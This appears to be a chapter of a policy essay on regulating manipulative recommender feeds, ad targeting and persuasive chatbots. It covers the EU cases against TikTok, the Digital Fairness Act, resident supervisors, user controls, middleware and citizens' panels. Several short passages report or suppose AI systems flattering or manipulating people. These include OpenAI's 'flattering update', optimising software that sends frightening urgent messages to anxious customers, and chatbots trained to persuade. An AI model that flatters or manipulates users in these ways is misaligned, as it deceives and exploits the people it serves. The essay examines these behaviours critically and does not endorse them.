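The European Commission's February findings, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concerned infinite scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. The Commission said TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It found that users could easily dismiss the app's time limits, and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scrolling, introduce effective breaks and change its recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and vowed to challenge them by every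 available means.

The November findings concerned the feed's objective. The European Commission explained in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it the feed recommends. This can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission concluded that TikTok had not properly assessed this risk or done enough to reduce it.

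Officials told reporters they had deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, which are harmless individually but may not be when users watch hundreds in a row. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and specialists in system design. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. They also had TikTok's internal documents and data, but one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

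That remark is encouraging for regulators, given how long a full review of TikTok's code would take. The Commission's evidence is harder for anyone else to judge, because it keeps its test methods secret so that platforms can't design around them. TikTok may inspect the file, but for now the public has to take much of it on trust. Amnesty International's experiments point the same way as the Commission's evidence. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) describes one in which an account that had watched a few sad videos was getting a stream of depressive ones, some about suicide, in less than an hour. Such experiments show that the feed can do this, but not how many real users it happens to.

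TikTok may know more about that. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which described a control group of about 10 percent of users who didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old American boy who took his own life in 2022. Comparing such a group with everyone else is the most reliable way to measure whether a safeguard works, but it means withholding the safeguard from people who may need it, and TikTok did so without telling them.

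### The changes the Commission wants

According to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026), the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly.

When a feed ranks videos, predicted viewing time can outweigh a user's stated wishes. Suppose the feed gives each video one point for every second she will probably watch, and subtracts 15 points if she has tapped "not interested" on that topic. If she has done so for weight loss, a weight-loss video that would hold her for 45 seconds scores 30, and a cooking video that would hold her for 20 seconds scores 20. The weight-loss video ranks first even though she has asked not to see it. If the feed used only her stated wishes, the cooking video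 would rank first.

A company could obey a ban on using viewing time to rank videos and still produce nearly the same ranking by predicting whether a user will finish a video or replay it. The Commission could extend the ban to anything that closely tracks viewing time, but that would cover many ordinary signals, including likes and comments. Viewing time also has a legitimate use, which is to identify clickbait that people open and leave within seconds. Regulating TikTok's results instead of its signals would avoid some of these problems. A regulator could limit how often the feed repeats a sensitive topic after someone has asked for less of it, and leave the choice of signals to the engineers.

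The same difficulty affects the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. It would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, a provision that officials say the TikTok investigation inspired. Read literally, "solely" would allow a feed that weights engagement at 99 percent and a child's stated interests at 1 percent.

TikTok also rejected the November findings, calling them "fundamentally inaccurate" and saying that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The findings remain preliminary. TikTok can reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. As of 16 November, TikTok had not yet given its formal response.

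If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker mentions a report that ByteDance hoped for sales of as much as $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum at about $11 billion. Whether a fine of that size would deter anyone depends on how long the case takes. Suppose a feature raises a company's worldwide revenue by a share g each year, and it takes regulators T years to act. The feature pays for itself, even with a maximum fine, if:

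g × T > 6%

The Commission took 2.7 years from opening its case to reach its finding on the feed, so g, the feature's yearly gain as a share of the company's worldwide revenue, would have to exceed 2.2 percent to outweigh a maximum fine. If Europe supplies a fifth of that revenue and the feature runs only there, it would have to raise European revenue by more than 11 percent, which is a lot for one feature. But if the company thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of receiving a maximum fine, the required increase in European revenue falls to about 2.8 percent. These figures treat extra revenue as pure profit, so the true thresholds are higher. The maximum fine is large enough to deter companies, but they may not expect to pay it.

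Dittmer blames the slowness on the design of the law. Companies write their own assessments, and regulators then have to prove that the assessments fall short of a standard nobody has clearly defined. Dittmer wants binding design standards, with companies having to prove that they meet them. That would speed up cases but cost honest companies more. It also brings back the problem of writing standards precise enough to enforce but not so precise that engineers can evade them.

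### Banning manipulative design

The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would set some of those standards for consumer law. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments have taken a position yet.

Article 10 would forbid traders to design or run online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The DSA already has a similar ban, but it applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law covers. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, Article 10 would cover every trader with a website or app, including the pharmacy. Unlike Article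 5 of the AI Act, it would apply even if the design was unlikely to cause anyone significant harm.

The ban could also cover feeds. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a decision that consumer law protects. A regulator could then argue that the news app distorts its readers' behaviour by using alarming stories to keep them on the page. The app's owner would reply that an interface means buttons and menus, not the choice of stories, and a court would have to decide.

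An annex would list deceptive designs that are illegal in all circumstances. Regulators can apply a blacklist quickly because they only have to show that a company used a listed design. EU law already has a blacklist of unfair commercial practices, which includes false claims that an offer is about to end. The loan advert with the invented midnight deadline would therefore break the law, whether a person or software wrote it. Lists also go out of date quickly, because software that tries thousands of wordings and keeps the ones that sell may soon find an unlisted one that works as well as a false deadline.

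The Commission would therefore get the power to add designs to the new list by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that normally takes effect unless the Parliament or the governments object. This takes months, while a new law would take years. That is still slow compared with a model that updates every hour, but tricks that work on people tend to last longer than any version of a model.

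Critics disagree about whether this power goes too far. EU treaties let legislators delegate only the non-essential parts of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether an outright ban is essential. Sibony and colleagues, by contrast, want the Commission to be able to update the whole blacklist, including the part about offline practices. They also think the proposal's title is misleading, since the rules would cover shops and doorstep sales as well as apps. Companies would have 12 months to redesign their interfaces once the law was in force, which the blog considers short.

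Article 12, on profiling, is much narrower than Article 10. It would ban targeted adverts based on profiling if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the person is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health or religion. Large platforms already face similar limits under the DSA, so the ban would mainly affect other traders. Traders wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is a minor, which protects privacy but gives them a reason to avoid finding out.

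The Commission's own impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities in general, but Article 12 doesn't include it. The miserable woman who sees the blanket advert is an adult, so Article 12 wouldn't apply unless a regulator treats her low mood as health data. The shop might still break the general rules on unfair practices, because the proposal recognises that someone's circumstances can make them vulnerable. But those circumstances must be grave enough to impair her judgment, and a bad evening probably wouldn't meet that test.

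The Commission could enforce the law itself in cases that affect much of the EU and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The proposal would also ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its rules on digital fairness. This may help prevent obvious evasions, such as hiding the switches that traders would have to offer for features like autoplay.

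### When companies leave the market

A company can also respond to a strict rule by giving up the business it covers. The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Political adverts must carry a label that shows who paid for them, which election they concern and details of any targeting. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only if they collected it from those people and obtained their separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation forbids profiling based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity or political opinions, even with consent.

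Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta followed in July 2025, and its ban also covers adverts about social issues. Both companies blamed legal uncertainty and the practical difficulty of complying. Those complaints may be sincere, because the definition of a political advert is broad and the penalties are high. But political adverts earn these companies a tiny part of their revenue, so they lost little money by dropping them.

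Lawmakers wanted to make targeted political adverts more transparent, but two of the biggest sellers of online advertising stopped selling them. People who worry about microtargeting may count that as a success, though politicians can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, and rankers still determine who sees those posts. The change hurts new parties with few followers, which have lost a cheap way to introduce themselves, more than it hurts famous politicians. Charities that campaign on issues such as climate change can no longer advertise those campaigns on Meta's platforms either. The withdrawal also leaves more of the influence to rankers, whose output doesn't need to be labelled. The X experiment suggests that a ranker can shift political attitudes without anyone paying for an advert.

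### Banning data instead of practices

Regulators could try to limit the data a system learns from. In November 2025, the law professor Martin Skladany proposed in the magazine *Noema* that governments ban the use of certain data to train AI. A company's data sources change slowly, and inspectors can check a list of them without judging millions of conversations. The effect of a ban would depend on which data it covers.

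For targeting, the main problem is substitutes. Suppose a law stops the pharmacy from using symptom searches. Its software might notice that people who open the app late at night respond to the urgent message. Say this clue picks out 60 percent of the 10,000 anxious customers, and wrongly picks out 5 percent of the other 90,000. The software then has a group of 6,000 anxious customers and 4,500 calm ones. The urgent message would sell to:

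(6,000 × 6% + 4,500 × 1%) / 10,500 = 3.9%

Two percent of the same group would buy after receiving the neutral message, so the software would keep sending the urgent one. The ban would spare 4,000 anxious customers but not the other 6,000, and it would expose 4,500 calm people to a frightening message they would not have received before.

A ban on using personal data would probably weaken persuasive chatbots even less. In the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal details made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, while choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion helped much more. Records of which arguments changed people's minds are therefore a better target for regulation than data on people's ages or party loyalties. Legislators could forbid companies to train on such records without a licence. That rule wouldn't stop companies from instructing chatbots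 to use plenty of facts, which worked just as well in the study.

It would also hamper useful work. Researchers need examples of manipulation to build monitors that detect it, and a record of what persuades people looks much like a record of what helps them understand. The health department's system, for example, learns from who books a flu jab. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because a trained model keeps what it has learned after the company deletes the data, and anyone can download open models that developers trained before the ban.

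### Supervisors who stay

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US federal regulator, assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks all year round, whereas an auditor visits once a year and an investigator arrives after something has gone wrong. The examiners can look at a bank's records whenever they need to, and the OCC can order the bank to change its conduct.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

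The comparison with banks is only partly right. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't turn its examiners away. They can criticise Anthropic in public but can't order it to do anything. Belli's list of companies that withdrew researchers' access suggests that such invitations may not last. A law could guarantee access and let supervisors delay a release, although nobody has yet shown that this would work for an AI company.

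### Would residents suit a feed or an ad system?

In some respects, resident supervision would suit feeds better than audits do. A platform decides most changes to its ranking from the results of experiments. A resident could see those results before the company acted on them, and ask for figures nobody had thought to calculate, such as how a change affects people who watch a lot of sad videos. At the pharmacy, one such question would have exposed the anxious tenth. Before OpenAI released its flattering update, a resident could have read the staff's doubts about it in their Slack channel.

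Residents couldn't study every experiment. If a platform ran 2,000 ranking experiments a year and had six residents who each worked 220 days, they would have 1,320 working days, or about two thirds of a day for each experiment. If they studied only the 100 most important, they would have about 13 days for each. They would need a clear rule for choosing, or the company would choose for them by deciding which experiments to mention.

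They would also need different skills from METR, which specialises in testing what AI models can do. Supervising a feed takes statisticians who can find small effects across millions of people, and psychologists who can judge whether those effects are harmful. Advertising is harder to supervise because several companies share the work. In a case like the loan advert, the social network would be the best place to start, since it sees who gets which advert.

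**Independence.** A state employee stationed at a social network could start hinting at which stories should do well. The danger is greater there than at a bank, because a feed carries criticism of the government. Legislators could give the job to a body outside the government, with fixed funding and a narrow mandate. Its staff would measure and report the ranking's effects, and the law would forbid them to ask the network to show more or less of any political view.

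Anthropic's power to redact is narrow, but a similar power could do more damage in advertising, where the most important facts are often trade secrets. An auditor might find that an ad system shows urgent loan adverts to unemployed people three times as often as to others. If the company is allowed to redact the product, the group and the number, nothing useful is left in the published report. A reasonable compromise would be to give the regulator the full report and publish a redacted version that states the number of deletions and the reason for each. Both versions should leave out users' private messages.

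**Capture.** Supervisors who work alongside the people they supervise can come to share their views or hope for a job with them. Having supervisors on site also doesn't guarantee that they will act on problems. The OCC had examiners at Wells Fargo while employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened what may have been millions of accounts without customers' permission. The regulator's 2017 review found that its staff had learned of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales practices by early 2010 and had not followed them up properly. The bank's staff were pursuing a badly chosen objective, much as the pharmacy's software does.

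Rotation would help. A resident might move on after two or three years and wait another two before accepting a job at the company. Requiring residents to publish their unanswered questions might help more, because a complaint is harder to drop once other people know about it.

Six resident supervisors at $300,000 a year each, including overheads, would cost $1.8 million a year. Meta earned that much about every four minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A levy on companies to fund this supervision would have precedent, since American banks already pay fees that fund the OCC, and large platforms pay the European Commission an annual fee for supervision under the DSA. With a levy, supervisors would not depend on a contract with the company they oversee, whereas auditors do.

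A local newspaper with an app and 50,000 readers could never afford six residents, and they would learn little there anyway if the paper rents its ranking software. It would make more sense to put them at the supplier, where engineers decide what the software optimizes for at every newspaper that uses it.

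## Control by users and by bodies acting for them

One argument for giving people control of the systems that influence them is that they know their own aims. A supervisor inside a company can count how many sad videos a feed shows someone, but the viewer is better placed to say whether she wants them, since she may be grieving or training as a counsellor. A second argument concerns consent. Benn and Lazar call users' consent hollow, partly because people have no reasonable alternative to a company's terms, and a real choice of feeds would give them one. A third argument is that if millions of people each controlled their own feed, no minister or chief executive could change what all of them see.

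The weakest instruments let people refuse a company's ranking, and the strongest let them replace it.

### Off switches

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, but some companies have made that feed unattractive. In its complaint about YouTube, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, says that people who switch off the default recommendations get a blank screen and lose their watch history. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra rated several services in *How to turn off recommendation algorithms on the main social media platforms*. Sitra gave Pinterest one point out of five because it couldn't find a switch, and thought Snapchat's version was probably legal but "as bad an experience as possible".

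*Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta shortly before the Dutch election of October 2025. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. The Amsterdam court ruled that making people choose "again and again" causes choice fatigue and breaks the law. It ordered Meta to remember the choice and make the option easy to reach.

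Meta said the changes would take six to twelve months. It made them in about three, but that was more than two months after the election. Since then, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), most Dutch users have been able to choose between Meta's profiled feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. An appeal court upheld the order in March 2026. Meta has taken the procedural questions to the Dutch Supreme Court, and if it wins, Dutch users may lose the new switch.

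The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require companies to let users turn off particular features. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counters that reward people for coming back every day) and some interactions with AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, the duty would cover features that a company designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog explains that any breach of the proposal's digital fairness duties would automatically count as an unfair practice. A regulator would therefore only have to show that the switch was missing, not that anyone's behaviour had changed. Turning off autoplay, however, doesn't change which video the ranking system puts next.

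A chronological feed is also biased towards accounts that post often. In the 2020 study of Facebook and Instagram, users who were moved to chronological feeds spent less time on the apps but saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. Switching off an algorithmic feed also does not undo some of its effects, such as the follows that Gauthier and colleagues traced to X's algorithm.

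Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many people use these switches. Fabbri notes that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out. About a quarter of the participants in the X experiment had already chosen the chronological feed, but they were active users who had agreed to join a study, so the share among all users may be quite different.

### Stated wishes and observed behaviour

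Most people don't want to give up recommendations. They could tell the ranker what they want, and the company could give their answer priority over their clicks. In the earlier example of weight-loss videos, predicted viewing time outweighed a tap on "not interested". A ranker that put the user's answer first would remove those videos, then use predicted viewing time only to order the rest.

Existing tools are cruder. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* found that Meta and TikTok mainly offered filters for particular words or hashtags. Someone who filters out "diet" may still see clips called "what I eat in a day". In December 2025, Instagram began showing American users an editable list of the topics it inferred they liked in short videos. This is an improvement, but only Meta can see how much the list affects recommendations compared with viewing time.

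The buttons may also do very little. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers for *Does This Button Work?* (2022). Pressing "not interested" prevented only about 11 percent of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" about 43 percent. Auditors also have trouble checking such controls. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) quotes TikTok's auditors at KPMG, who couldn't determine whether the controls had properly altered recommendations throughout the audit period because they lacked evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems in that time. Fast adaptation thus creates another problem, since a control that works now may stop working within a few months.

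Stated wishes are also an imperfect guide. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) used six months of records from 1,583 users of a mobile news app to compare the topics they chose with what the app recommended and what they clicked. The chosen topics matched the clicks better than chance but covered only part of what people read most. Recommendations and clicks also differed in how concentrated they were on a few topics, by 0.082 on an index that sums the squares of each topic's share. That is roughly the difference between reading four topics equally and reading three equally.

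Someone who ticks "science" and then reads about football may have failed to do what she intended, or she may have forgotten to tick "sport". It is impossible to tell which from Park's records. An app could ask her now and then, which would be more reliable than guessing from only what she ticked or only what she read. Park's result also means that an overseer can't tell from a list of users' chosen topics what the app gave them.

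### Middleware and Bluesky

Even if a company takes users' wishes seriously, it still writes the software that ranks what they see. Middleware is independent software that ranks or filters a platform's content on the user's behalf. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford proposed it in 2020 to reduce the power of large platforms over political debate without giving that power to the state. A Facebook user could have a newspaper, a church or a consumer group rank her feed, and she could change provider without losing touch with her friends.

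In 2021, the legal scholar Daphne Keller pointed out several practical problems with middleware. It isn't clear who would pay for it, and each provider might have to repeat expensive work such as finding hate speech in dozens of languages. Privacy is an even harder problem, because ranking someone's feed means reading posts that her friends shared only with her. Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users through an app that only about 270,000 people had installed.

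Bluesky, a social network built on open standards, avoids much of the privacy problem because its posts are public. Anyone can run a custom feed. The feed's server reads new posts from across the network and sends the app an ordered list of selected posts, which the app fetches and displays. People have built tens of thousands of feeds, including some for a single hobby or profession, and a user can keep several and switch between them with a tap.

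Bluesky passed 40 million accounts in late 2025, when Instagram had about three billion monthly users. Outsiders can count Bluesky's feeds and the likes each has received, but not the time people spend in them, so they can't tell how many users rely on the feeds that Bluesky itself supplies. The operator of a custom feed can also change its objective overnight or take money to promote certain posts. Users can easily leave the feed if they notice this, but they may not notice.

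Chatbots don't fit this approach well, because they have no list of posts for outside software to reorder. Users can switch to another chatbot or run a personal monitor that warns them about manipulation, but neither gives them a say in how a model learned to persuade.

### Re-ranking X without its permission

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) showed that outsiders can change a feed's effects without the platform's cooperation. They built an extension for the Chrome and Edge browsers that intercepted a person's "For You" feed on X and sent it to their own server. There, a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. The server then returned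 the feed in a new order, which added about three seconds to the loading time when someone first opened it.

The experiment ran for ten days in summer 2024, during the US presidential campaign. The first three days involved no changes, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the experiment.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
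| What the extension did | Moved them far down the feed | Inserted extra ones |
| Change in exposure | −91 percent | +23 percent |
| Change in warmth towards the other party, out of 100 | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals, and both come close to zero. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effects to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. While scrolling, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness out of 100, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey. The team didn't measure how long the change in warmth lasted.

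This is good evidence that middleware could matter. The re-ranking had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform might be able to adopt something similar without losing much business. A larger study could still find a small loss.

The extension could only work with the posts X sent. To insert hostile posts, the researchers had to take them from other participants' feeds, and a user who wanted more local news could not get it if X never supplied any. The extension worked only in a desktop browser, so participants had to avoid the phone app for ten days. Because the researchers chose what to demote, the experiment shows that outsiders can control a feed but does not show that users would choose well with the same tool.

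About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. That is useful in an experiment, but it also means a middleware provider with a political agenda could slant a feed without its customers noticing. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that "censorship concerns" had led the team not to remove anything.

Platforms can also block such tools. In 2021, Facebook banned Louis Barclay, a developer whose extension let people empty their feeds by unfollowing everyone at once. The researcher Ethan Zuckerman later asked an American court to confirm that a similar tool would be legal. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because Zuckerman hadn't finished building the tool. Without a legal right to use outside software, users have this kind of control only as long as the platform allows it.

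### Defaults, bad choices and unpaid work

Most people never change a default setting. Madrian and Shea (2001) found that 49 percent of new employees at an American company joined its pension plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86 percent when the company enrolled everyone who didn't object. Feeds may differ from pensions, but people have even less reason to study the settings of an app they open to pass five minutes.

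Suppose a video app has a million adult users, 600,000 of whom would rather not have autoplay, and one in ten users ever changes a setting. Having autoplay on by default leaves 540,000 people with a feature they don't want, while having it off leaves 360,000 without one they would have liked. The choice of default affects far more people than the existence of a switch. Having autoplay off by default also gives a company that profits from it a strong reason to make the "on" button easy to find.

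The Commission considered switching such features off by default for everyone. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises EDRi on policy, reports that it decided against this partly because it feared disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She finds that hard to accept, citing the Commission's own consultation, in which 58 percent of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to opt in. But people who answer consultations are hardly typical, and this figure excludes those who opposed any action. People v. Big Tech's *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender* reports on a better sample, a 2024 YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland. In that survey, 61 percent favoured ending profiling by default and 9 percent opposed it. However, campaigners commissioned the survey, and people may like the idea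 more than the resulting feed.

Her larger complaint is that off switches leave users to protect themselves from features that companies have carefully tested on them. She expects companies to repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they made the consent process difficult and then blamed privacy law for the annoyance. She also worries that a company accused of manipulation could cite the switch in its defence.

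Shirali's model, in which only far-sighted users can steer a feed, supports part of this complaint. The difficulty of steering also depends on how other users behave, because the system has to infer each user's type. Someone who wants calm music has to work harder to stand out if most people who look like her to the system want the distracting songs.

Users don't have to do this much work. California already requires many companies to honour a signal, sent by the browser to every website, that opts the user out of the sale of their data. From January 2027, browsers will have to offer this signal. A similar one could let users turn off profiling in every feed with one choice. The Digital Fairness Act's ban on repeatedly asking people to reverse a decision would help keep that choice in place. Delegating to a feed provider reduces the work further, though users then have to decide which provider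 to trust.

A different worry is that people will choose what harms them. Someone with an eating disorder might build a feed of nothing but weight-loss videos without any company manipulating her into it. Choices that are healthy for individuals may also be bad for public debate. When Milli and colleagues (2025) ranked Twitter posts by what users said they wanted, people saw less anger and hostility, but also fewer posts from the other political side.

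Liberals usually defend letting adults choose their own feeds, even bad ones, by pointing out that adults may also buy foolish books and that laws on illegal content and children's safety would still apply. This is a fair argument when the harm falls on the person choosing, at least if she chose calmly. An app could let people set limits in the morning that take a day to loosen, so that they can't undo them during a bad evening. The argument is weaker when a choice harms people who haven't consented to it, as when a man picks a feed that encourages violence against his neighbours.

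### Bodies that act for users

Individual settings can't change what a system optimises for everyone else. Three proposals would have somebody look after users' interests collectively.

| Proposal | What it could decide | How often | Tried at scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information fiduciary | Which uses of people's data would betray them | The company decides daily; courts review disputes | No |
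| Data trust | Who may use members' data, and for what | At each contract or renewal | Only small pilots |
| Citizens' panel | The system's objective and its limits | Perhaps once or twice a year | Yes, but as advice |

The law professor Jack Balkin developed the idea of information fiduciaries in a 2016 article. Doctors and lawyers know far more than their clients, who have to trust them with private facts. The law therefore makes them fiduciaries, who owe their clients care, confidentiality and loyalty. Balkin argued that online companies are in a similar position and should owe similar duties. A pharmacist who frightened a nervous customer into buying a pointless test would be disloyal. Balkin's proposal would hold the pharmacy to a comparable standard if its app did the same, even if no one had programmed the app to use that tactic.

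Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that Facebook's shareholders profit when users spend longer on the service and reveal more. Doctors, by contrast, don't usually earn their living by selling advertisers access to their patients. Khan and Pozen also feared that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking them up or banning their business model.

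Balkin replied that companies must obey the law even when it costs their shareholders money, and that a duty of loyalty would be one more law. That deals with the legal conflict but not the commercial one, because a company that makes its money from attention would test the limits of the duty every day, and courts would take years to define them. The duty is also unclear when users disagree about what serves them. In the United States, a bill with duties of this kind, the Data Care Act, has been introduced in the Senate several times since 2018 but has not become law. India's 2023 data protection law uses the term "data fiduciaries", but mostly as a new name for organisations that decide how to use personal data.

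In a **data trust**, an independent trustee manages data rights for a group of members and bargains on their behalf. A trust could let a health department learn from its members' vaccination records but refuse a lender that wanted to find people who had lost their jobs. Britain's Open Data Institute ran pilots in 2019 on subjects such as food waste and the illegal wildlife trade, which have little to do with social networks. Benn and Lazar's argument about consent also applies to data trusts, because if a trust withdraws a tenth of users' data, the company still has enough data to make predictions about those users. The trust would have more leverage if its members were also willing to leave the service together.

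Citizens' panels come closest to controlling the objective. Facebook tried the alternative of letting all users vote. From 2009, it promised to be bound by votes on its policies if 30 percent of users took part. In the last vote, in 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed the company's changes, which included abolishing the votes. Turnout was below 0.1 percent of more than a billion users, so the result was not binding and Facebook made the changes.

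A panel avoids the turnout problem by inviting a random sample of people and paying them for their time. Members can also question experts. For the news app, they might decide that it should give a higher rank to stories readers are still glad to have read a week later, and that it should show nobody more than two alarming health stories a day. Engineers would have to turn the decision into numbers, and the panel would need to see the results before confirming its decision.

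Companies have consulted large groups of the public about their products. In 2022, Meta and Stanford brought together about 6,000 people from 32 countries online to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model to follow the result. These exercises show that large groups can discuss such questions and that a company can train a model on their answers. But the companies chose the questions and were free to ignore the answers. No panel appears to have had the power to set the objective of a major feed or ad system and enforce its decision.

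A random panel can also miss the people most at risk. If a tenth of users are anxious, a panel of 150 would include about 15 of them. But if a problem affects one user in 1,000, there is an 86 percent chance (0.999¹⁵⁰) that nobody on the panel has it. Organisers could reserve seats for such groups, but only if someone had already measured who was being harmed.
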